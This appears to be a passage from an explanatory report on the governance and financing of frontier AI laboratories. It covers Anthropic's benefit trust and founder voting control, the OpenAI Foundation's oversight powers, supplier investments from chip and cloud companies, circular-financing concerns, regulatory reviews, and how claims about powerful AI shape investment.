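The listing changed who could overrule the trust. After reading the full filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. Two other reports are consistent with this. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues, and Popular AI described Class E as voting on specified protections.

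The exact thresholds are in the trust and founder agreements that Anthropic filed as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its registration statement. The older percentages refer to classes of preferred stock from before the listing. An 85% rule would also work very differently with today's distribution of votes, since the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes on top of their own.

The change makes it harder for investors to use the override and easier for management to use it. No group of public shareholders can remove the trust without the founders, so a hostile investor gains little by buying shares to try to remove it. But the founders run the company that the trust is supposed to check. The outcome of a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees could depend on whether employees side with their managers.

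Employees have reasons both to support the trust and to oppose it. Many own stock and would lose money if the trust delayed a profitable product. But they also know more than any outsider about what the company is building, and some joined because of its stated purpose. OpenAI's staff revolted in support of Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in 2023, but one crisis at one company doesn't show how another company's employees would vote.

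### When founders disagree or leave

The members of the Founder LLC decide by majority how to use its 50.1%. Any four of the seven members can direct the whole block, and the other three have no separate share of it. Besides Dario and Daniela Amodei, Popular AI lists Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan as members. Ben Mann, another co-founder, is not a member. Anthropic told Dina (2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*) that it is still fair to call Mann a co-founder, so being a co-founder does not by itself give someone a say in the vote.

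If the members cannot reach a majority, the LLC casts its votes in the same proportions as Class A shareholders. Suppose one member has left and the other six are split three to three over a candidate for the board. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the candidate, the LLC also casts 60% of its votes for the candidate, who wins. Public investors therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked. This gives founders who expect the public to agree with them a reason to refuse a compromise.

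A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to the report that Ya Libnan reposted. But Lichtenberg reports that each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. A founder who started with about 240 million shares would then hold 4.8 million, or roughly 0.03% of the company.

The Class F share lasts as long as three founders remain. Two of those three are a majority, so in the extreme case two people who together own about 0.06% of Anthropic could direct 50.1% of the general votes. To hold the same share of votes with the 100-vote shares reportedly planned for Thinking Machines Lab, the founding team would need to keep just under 1% of the company.

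Once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, the Class F share ends and Class A holders elect the three directors the trust does not choose. (In the Reuters report, based on the early copy, founders' successors also counted toward the minimum, which would let the arrangement last longer.) The trust keeps its four seats and no longer faces a block of founders with a majority of the votes. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust's power may therefore be greatest many years from now, while some of the most dangerous decisions about AI could come much sooner.

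### How the trustees are chosen and what they can do

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to a later Anthropic announcement, they do so "in consultation with Anthropic". Consultation is weaker than a veto, but it lets the company comment on the people who will choose most of its directors.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving when Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026. The other trustees at that point were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management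 and investors.

Under the charter in force before the listing, the company had to notify the trust before taking certain major steps. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice lets trustees raise an objection with their directors while the deal can still be stopped, but does not itself give trustees the power to stop it.

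According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They do not approve models, set the safety budget or decide what Claude will refuse to do. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it. If that failed, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to order the chief executive to stop, or replace them with directors who would, and Anthropic could release the model before they succeeded.

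The release decision might not come before the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a question. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. Its example of the trust's work was making sure that leaders have incentives to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing speed to market.

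### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's mission body is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that kept control of the for-profit business in the October 2025 reorganization. Stokel-Walker puts the foundation's stake at 26%. Funding rounds in 2026 diluted that to a little over a fifth, but the foundation's authority over the board does not depend on the size of its stake. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.

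The foundation also has a power over releases that Anthropic's trust lacks. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision without dismissing anyone.

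The attorneys general of California and Delaware added further conditions in exchange for not opposing the reorganization. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary PBC duty to balance interests, and stricter than the purpose of Anthropic's trust, whose trustees must make sure the company balances shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

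Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens these powers. As foundation directors, they may have to decide whether to remove themselves from the company's board or halt a release they had already supported as company directors. In response, the attorneys general required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, serve only on the foundation's board.

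The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Two independent directors can insist on seeing evidence and make a dispute harder to hide, but they cannot outvote a larger group that serves on both boards.

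### Criticisms of the two designs

The most basic objection is that insiders chose the people meant to oversee them. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in the choice might help preserve the mission, or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Anthropic replies that its search was long and that the trustees have no financial stake. Turnover since 2023 helps the company's case somewhat, because the trustees, not the board, elected the later trustees. Still, the trustees consulted the company on each choice, and a body that picks its own successors may keep picking people like its current members.

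Independence also doesn't guarantee expertise in AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees of October 2026 know a lot about public health, national security, finance and physics. That may be enough to choose sensible directors, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular model is safe, so the trustees depend on Anthropic or outside experts for technical advice. Anthropic says it values expertise across a wide range of areas. The OpenAI Foundation's committee needs technical knowledge more than the trustees do, because it can be asked to judge one model at short notice.

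For several years, critics of Anthropic's trust focused on the failsafe. Outsiders did not know how large the required supermajorities were, and some feared that Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to abolish the trust. That fear largely lost its basis with the 2026 filing, which disclosed that the two companies' Class N shares carry no general vote. But the filing also gave critics a stronger reason to worry about the founders, whom many had regarded as the trust's allies against investors.

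Stokel-Walker writes that Anthropic's structure is very hard to change because several parties must agree. This requirement offers protection only to the extent that the parties want different things. The founders hire and promote the employees, and both groups own stock, so requiring consent from both provides less protection than requiring it from two unrelated groups would.

Complaints that Anthropic keeps its governance terms secret are now mostly out of date. In early October 2026, loops urged the company to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that the trust was apparently party to, because the voting agreement might restrict the trustees' choice of directors. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements, a stockholders' agreement and the investors' rights agreement. Rijo found that the commercial contracts filed with them were heavily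 redacted, which makes it harder to judge how much influence suppliers have.

OpenAI remains harder to examine. Its agreement with California is public, but Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that companies like it do not have to publish much, which makes it hard to know how well they are governed. Outsiders can read that the safety committee may halt a release, but they cannot find out how often it has objected to one.

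Aprill considers the final settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worries about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation itself has the same conflict of interest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth over $180 billion in early 2026, so if halting a model cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $18 billion that it could have spent on the public good. Its directors might sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay.

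Anthropic's trustees cannot own its stock, so they would lose no money from a similar halt and would not face the same temptation. But the directors they elect make the decisions, and the rule does not prevent those directors from being paid in stock. An investor or regulator checking the trust's independence should therefore also look at the pay and holdings of its four directors.

Owners worry about the opposite problem, that a mission body may do too much. Fortune (2026) reports on *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about "mission guardians" who can override investors. Such guardians can impose large losses on owners and are hard to remove. By Fortune's count, only three companies have had them: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune calls the Ben & Jerry's case a spectacular failure and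 says OpenAI's has already melted down once. Ben & Jerry's agreed to an independent board to protect its social mission when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, and the two companies later fought in public over Ben & Jerry's political activism.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often the design fails, and an ice cream company's disputes are weak evidence about the value of stopping a dangerous AI system. But the incentive problem is real. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in total at the offering price, so a mistaken decision that reduced their value by 5% would cost shareholders about $70 billion and the trustees nothing. Anthropic's founders and employees can correct a trust that behaves badly, but investors who hold only Class A shares must rely on the founders to do it for them.

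The two designs also differ in who can enforce the mission body's duties. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a legal form that serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A member of the public who thinks the trustees have been too timid cannot. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general can act against it on the public's behalf. They hold no shares in the company, but they have to win elections, have many other duties, and may hesitate to confront one of their state's most valuable companies.

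## Taking investment from chip and cloud suppliers

Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, but few shareholders have more influence over what the company can do. They rent it the chips that run Claude, resell Claude to their own cloud customers, and build competing models. An investor that also does business with the company is called a strategic investor. For a frontier laboratory, the most important are chip makers and the cloud providers that rent out computing in their data centers.

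Usually, the supplier buys shares in the laboratory, which then spends much of the money on the supplier's chips or computing. The laboratory gets cash and scarce computing capacity, while the supplier gets a large customer and a stake in its future value.

### Following $10 billion through the accounts

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make.

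| Step | Chip maker | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share sale | Pays $10 billion and records shares worth $10 billion | Receives $10 billion and issues new shares |
| Chip sale | Receives $10 billion and records it as revenue | Pays $10 billion and records chips worth $10 billion |
| Making the chips | Pays $4 billion | — |
| Afterwards | $4 billion less cash, $10 billion of shares, $6 billion of profit before tax | Same cash as before, $10 billion of chips |

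In effect, the chip maker has swapped chips that cost it $4 billion for a stake in the laboratory. Nothing in the accounts is false, but the $10 billion of revenue came from a customer spending the chip maker's own money. If the chip maker's shareholders mistake the sale for lasting demand and value the company at 20 times its profits, the extra $6 billion of profit adds $120 billion to its market value. (A cloud provider would record the revenue gradually, as the laboratory used the computing, and the laboratory would record an expense instead of an asset.)

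Negotiating both sales together also makes both prices less reliable. Suppose the shares are worth $8 billion and so are the chips. The two companies can agree on $10 billion for each, and neither is worse off than at $8 billion. But the chip maker reports 25% more revenue, and the laboratory's headline valuation is 25% higher. Outside investors who rely on that valuation in the next funding round would overpay.

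### If demand falls short

If the laboratory's customers pay well for what the chips produce, it can pay for its next order with that revenue, and the chip maker's investment has created a real customer. Suppose instead that the laboratory attracts few customers. It orders no chips the following year, and its shares fall until the chip maker's stake is worth $2 billion. The chip maker then records an $8 billion loss on the stake, which exceeds its earlier $6 billion profit and leaves it $2 billion worse off than if it had never made the chips. If it had sold them to an unrelated customer for cash, it would have kept the profit and lost only the future orders.

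A long contract makes the laboratory's shortfall worse. If the laboratory promised to buy $10 billion of computing a year for five years, the supplier's investment covers the first year, and the other $40 billion has to come from customers or new investors. With $3 billion a year available from customers, the laboratory is $7 billion short in each of the remaining four years. Selling the chips or subletting the computing may not raise much, because other laboratories would probably be doing the same.

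Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their equipment. When many of those customers failed around 2000, the equipment makers lost both the loans and future sales.

### Microsoft and the general-intelligence clause

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 set the pattern for later deals. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a license to its technology. The license covered only what OpenAI developed before it reached AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that had happened.

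The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the nonprofit's control, but it also gave OpenAI bargaining power. Suppose the license was worth $10 billion a year to Microsoft for seven years. The total would be $70 billion if Microsoft were sure of keeping the license, but the expected total would be only about $32 billion if there were a 20% chance each year that the board ended it before Microsoft earned that year's $10 billion. The board could therefore extract concessions without declaring AGI. Press reports in December 2024 described a private agreement that tied the declaration to a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with OpenAI's public definition of AGI.

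The two companies changed these terms in October 2025, when Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the restructured company, and again in April 2026.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | An independent expert panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | No effect on payments to Microsoft |
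| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclude AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's purchases of computing | Microsoft could match rivals' offers | Microsoft gave up that right; OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion more from Azure | OpenAI can buy elsewhere |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other clouds | Mostly barred | Barred until AGI for developer access (the API) | Allowed for all products |
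| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light* also reports that Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. According to Fortune, the deal lifted a restriction on raising capital that OpenAI had been under since the 2019 partnership.

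The expert panel removed most of the board's power to surprise Microsoft by declaring AGI. The April 2026 changes went further. A declaration of AGI no longer stops OpenAI's payments, which removed a risk that was almost impossible for Microsoft to price. But the public lost a clause written to limit one investor's hold on very powerful AI, because ordinary commercial dates replaced it.

### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

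When Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Of the $50 billion, $35 billion was conditional on a stock exchange listing or a technical breakthrough.

By the end of July, Amazon had paid its full investment, even though OpenAI had met neither condition, according to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The Financial Times' sources said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, which had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon deal. Since OpenAI could already buy computing from other cloud providers, the main obstacle was probably Azure's exclusive right to offer developers access to OpenAI's models.

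An investor can waive a condition written for its own protection, and sometimes has good reason to. If the later payment bought shares at February's price, the shares Amazon bought for $35 billion would have been worth about $51 billion at November's valuation. The announced conditions also may not be the ones that matter most. Here they were a listing or a breakthrough, but a contract dispute was holding up the money.

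### NVIDIA's smaller commitment and AMD's warrant

In September 2025 NVIDIA announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of computing systems using NVIDIA's chips. The plan was a letter of intent that did not oblige NVIDIA to pay, so the $100 billion did not count as money raised. In February 2026 NVIDIA instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said the next month that the full $100 billion was unlikely because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

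In October 2025, AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. In return, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. OpenAI earns the right in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price passes set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

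The warrant works like a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for. OpenAI can sell shares it has earned and use the money to buy more chips, while AMD keeps its cash but gives up roughly a tenth of the company. Unlike an ordinary discount, this one rises and falls in value with AMD's share price. If the shares fall, OpenAI loses part of its discount at a time when the whole AI industry may be struggling.

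### Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic

In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). Rijo found that the milestones include revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out these targets in the published contract, along with the computing-capacity targets that Amazon's later payments depend on.

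Tying some of Google's investment to revenue targets protects Google from funding a failing company, but it means Anthropic gets the money when it needs it least. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). If Anthropic's sales fell short, it would still owe those payments and might not receive Google's conditional investment.

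In April, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) notes that other investors had recently offered to invest at over $800 billion. At $800 billion, the shares Amazon bought for $5 billion would have cost about $11.4 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the lower price to secure computing capacity. If so, its other shareholders paid for part of that capacity through dilution. The published figures don't show how much of the gap was payment for capacity and how much reflected a price agreed before the valuation jumped.

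Contracts limit how much of Anthropic Google and Amazon can own. Cape Fear Advisors reports the limits as 14.99% for Google and 12% for Amazon. But according to the prospectus, Amazon's stake after the listing is 14.6%, which appears to breach its limit.

The two percentages probably use different totals. Amazon held 1.936 billion of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, or 14.6%. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 293 million of Amazon's shares came from converting its notes at the listing. Without them, Amazon would still have had 12.4% of the outstanding shares, so a 12% limit measured that way would have blocked every conversion. The limit must therefore use a larger total, probably one that includes shares Anthropic may have to issue later, such as those promised to employees. If Amazon converted as many notes as the limit allowed, that total is about 16.1 billion shares, which is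 between the 13.2 billion outstanding and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors counted by including every further share listed in the prospectus.

The limit does more to delay Amazon's ownership than to reduce it. If Amazon could convert all its notes at once, it would hold 23.6% of the company.

### Broadcom as supplier, lender and shareholder

Broadcom designs AI chips with Google and leases equipment to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of that rent. Anthropic can borrow by giving Broadcom a note in place of part of a quarterly payment, so it receives no cash from the loan.

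The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, according to the Reuters report *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, published by KSL. As of its October filing, Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its listing.

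Broadcom's help comes with strict terms. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. The loan can cover a temporary shortage of cash, but not a financial collapse. If Anthropic misses certain payments or other obligations, much of the remaining rent could fall due immediately, and the company might be unable to use the loan to pay it.

Other lenders have since joined the arrangement. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom supports the chips' future value up to the amount of the senior loans, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying and used chips had become cheap, Broadcom could bear much of the loss, even though it had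 already recorded the sale.

### Supplier purchases in Anthropic's public offering

Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside its November 2026 listing. Google and NVIDIA bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $0.5 billion. They paid $83 a share, the same price as public buyers (Anthropic, 2026), which left a supplier little room to disguise a discount on chips by overpaying for the stock.

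Much of the $26 billion was money that suppliers had already promised. Google's and AMD's purchases each counted against an earlier commitment (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

| Supplier | Promised but unpaid before the listing | Bought at the listing | Still available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion |
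| Total | Up to $25 billion | $12.5 billion | Up to $12.5 billion |

AMD had agreed to pay in stages as Anthropic received and installed its chips. AMD has already paid the first $2.5 billion, so those stages will bring in no more money. Anthropic gained by receiving $12.5 billion for certain instead of waiting to meet conditions, but adding the November purchases to the earlier promises counts that money twice.

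NVIDIA's $10 billion may also have been promised earlier. In 2025, NVIDIA disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that this is the same investment. If so, at most $3.5 billion of the suppliers' $26 billion was new.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*, reports that AMD borrowed the $4.75 billion a few weeks after promising to invest up to $5 billion in its customer Anthropic. AMD has other uses for the cash, so the bonds may not have funded the investment. But if AMD borrows to buy shares in a customer, its bondholders' repayment depends partly on whether that customer can sell enough AI.

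### Leverage without votes

Suppliers hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, so they can't outvote the founders or elect a director. Their influence comes from their supply contracts.

Delivery matters most when computing power is scarce. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A laboratory that receives its chips six months late may release its next model six months late, a delay that a voting shareholder would find hard to cause. Funding from AMD also depends on deliveries, so a late shipment could delay both the chips and the money.

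A lender gains influence when the borrower is short of cash. Broadcom could demand changes in return for overlooking a missed payment, just as MPower's lenders gained the right to most of that company when it could not meet its cash requirement.

Microsoft's contract gave it exclusive rights over OpenAI's models. The threat of a lawsuit over that contract may have been enough for Microsoft to obstruct a rival's $50 billion investment in OpenAI without a majority of the votes.

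Cloud providers also learn a lot about the laboratories they supply. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. The providers keep a fee on those sales and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Google could use this information when it sells Gemini to the same businesses. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

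Ownership also gives a supplier a reason to treat the laboratory well. Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $147 billion at the offering price, so if withholding capacity cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Google would lose nearly $15 billion. Google would withhold capacity only if it expected its own AI business to gain more than that. Zinner points out that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A laboratory can reduce the danger by using several suppliers, as Anthropic does, although moving a model to different chips takes time and engineering work.

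### What competition authorities found

In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud providers had obtained large equity stakes, shares of revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions, and to limit the laboratories' dealings with others. The laboratories had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

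The staff said such partnerships could harm competition by leaving other developers short of computing power and skilled engineers, making it costly for the laboratories to change cloud providers, and giving the providers technical and business information that their rivals lack. The report did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered only whether the partnerships counted as mergers that it had the power to investigate, and decided in each case that they did not.

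| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not moved up to control |

The CMA made these decisions without assessing whether the partnerships were harmful. Anthropic is also much larger than it was in September 2024, so the reason the CMA gave in the Amazon case may no longer apply. Google's stake is limited to 14.99%, just below the 15% at which the CMA says it may examine whether a shareholder has material influence. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests how a supplier could keep its stake small enough to avoid review while gaining influence through supply contracts.

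### Circular financing or real demand

Critics call these deals circular financing because the money a supplier invests comes back to it as revenue. They worry that the companies' results support one another's valuations without enough outside customers to justify them. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the industry had made "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research said Broadcom had to follow NVIDIA's example, which suggests that competition can push suppliers to fund customers they would rather just sell to.

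Anthropic defends these deals by saying it needs the capacity to serve customers. When it announced more capacity from Google and Broadcom in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) attributed the purchase to "exponential growth" in its customer base. Any company signing such a contract would say this, but Anthropic's cash position supports the claim. Mowshowitz calculates from its October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations also brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. This suggests that most of the money Anthropic had spent so far came from customers rather than suppliers.

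Anthropic has also committed to spend much more with Google and Amazon than they have invested in it. Google has invested about $33 billion, including its purchase at the listing, which equals 27% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Google. Amazon's $18 billion equals 16% of its minimum. Even if Anthropic spent all of each supplier's investment with that supplier, it would have to find most of the money for these commitments elsewhere.

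OpenAI is more exposed to the criticism. It has real customers too, but in the accounts described earlier, its revenue covered only about 38% of its operating costs. It relied on investors for much of the rest, and several of its largest investors are also its suppliers.

The argument that demand is real holds up well for the revenue suppliers have already recorded, because Anthropic's past cash flow shows that people want Claude at current prices. It is much weaker for the orders suppliers expect under contracts that run until the 2030s. Past cash flow cannot show that customers will want several times as much usage in 2030, or that competition will leave the price high enough to pay for the chips.

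If those orders failed, some suppliers would suffer much more than others. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to each supplier equals 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Alphabet, Google's parent, and 39% at Broadcom. At Nscale, a smaller data center company, it is about 23 times current revenue. Amazon has more to lose as a shareholder than as a supplier. At the end of September, it valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic had promised to spend with it.

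Investors in a supplier can judge the risk by asking how much of its revenue comes from companies it has funded, and how much of that revenue the companies could pay using money from their own customers. Investors often can't find these figures in published accounts. Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data center hosts, but found only four that both sides named in their filings. Alphabet refers to Anthropic only as "a private company". Anthropic's lists of major shareholders and related parties leave out Amazon and Google because the lists cover only holders of voting stock.

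## Telling investors what the technology will do

The orders that suppliers expect in the 2030s and the trillion-dollar values that investors use to price a laboratory today both depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Investors get much of what they know about that technology from the company asking them for money.

### Why claims of very powerful AI raise money

In the earlier pricing example, an investor paid $1 billion for a stake that dilution later cut to 4% of the company. If success meant a company worth $1 trillion, the investor needed a 2.5% chance of success to break even. If the founder persuades the investor that success would mean $10 trillion instead, the break-even chance drops to 0.25%. Making success ten times as likely would have the same effect on the price, but would take years of research. Investors can ask for test results that bear on the chance of success, but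 nobody can test a claim about what a company will be worth after it builds a superintelligence.

Even a skeptic can find a large enough promised payoff hard to resist. An investor who thinks the founder is almost certainly wrong might still allow a 1% chance of being right, and 1% of a $400 billion payoff is $4 billion. One defense is to assign lower probabilities to larger payoffs, because a company worth $10 trillion has to build the technology and then keep the profits from going to rivals, governments and its own staff.

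A laboratory may have good reasons to show investors little evidence, since rivals could copy a published method and some methods might help people build dangerous systems. But a laboratory with nothing to show can give the same reasons. Suppose one in ten laboratories seeking money has a real breakthrough. If 90% of those would normally show it to investors, a laboratory that shows nothing has only about a 1% chance of having one. If secrecy is so common that only 20% would show it, that chance rises to about 8%. This is close to the original 10%, so investors learn almost nothing from a laboratory's silence, and weak laboratories benefit. Confidential access, like NVIDIA's at Safe Superintelligence, is one way to let an investor see evidence without publishing it.

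Fear of missing out weakens scrutiny further. The fear is partly rational, because missing a winner is expensive for a venture fund. But when several funds want the same shares, the founder can favor whichever asks the fewest questions. Investors who join late may also assume that the lead investor has checked the founder's claims, when the lead may have rushed too.

### Studies of labels and claims

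The effect of a claim is hard to measure because companies that make impressive claims may also be better companies. In 2019 the London venture firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies. It found that start-ups with the AI label raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology start-ups, and that about 40% of the companies showed no evidence of AI that mattered to their business.

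Outside databases had applied many of the labels, and real AI companies may raise more because computing is expensive, so the comparison does not show that a false label earns a 50% premium. It also measures the amount of money raised, not the price of a share. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* describes inflated valuations and widespread AI washing alongside genuine breakthroughs, but does not show a causal link between the valuations and the AI washing.

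Older research on company names comes closer to isolating the effect of the label. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied 95 listed companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected, whether or not the company did much business online. After the crash, Cooper and other colleagues found that companies dropping such names gained about 64% over 60 days. The name changes had not altered what the companies did, so investors were probably reacting to the label itself, which they favored during the boom and avoided after the crash. However, these were mostly small companies whose shares anyone could buy, and a fund negotiating a billion-dollar round has more opportunity to investigate.

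*Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) reports a randomized experiment on the fundraising site AngelList. Roughly 4,500 investors received emails about 21 real start-ups, with the facts each investor saw varied at random. Information about a strong founding team raised the rate at which investors clicked for more by about 13%, which fits the prices that investors have paid for laboratories run by well-known researchers. Information about sales or existing investors had no clear effect on average, which is some evidence against the idea that investors simply follow one another, at least when deciding whether to click. None of these studies tested a claim about AGI, and this one measured clicks rather than investments.

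### Warnings as advertising

AI companies also tell investors that their technology may cause a catastrophe. Some critics call this a sales technique, because warning that a product could end civilization implies that it is very powerful.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of its listing documents on June 1, 2026, and published an argument for pausing AI development three days later. According to Fortune (2026), the argument included claims that Claude produced more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that AI was heading toward "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and train their own successors. An investor could read these claims as a reason to pause AI development or to buy Anthropic's shares. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) calls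 the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential Anthropic's main selling point.

A warning can raise the share price even if investors believe all of it. Suppose they give a laboratory a 2% chance of success, which makes the stake in the earlier example worth $0.8 billion. The warning convinces them that the technology is much more powerful than they thought, so they raise the chance to 4%. It also convinces them that a quarter of those successes would end in a disaster that destroys the company. The stake is now worth 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion. The calculation is the same whether or not the person giving the warning is sincere.

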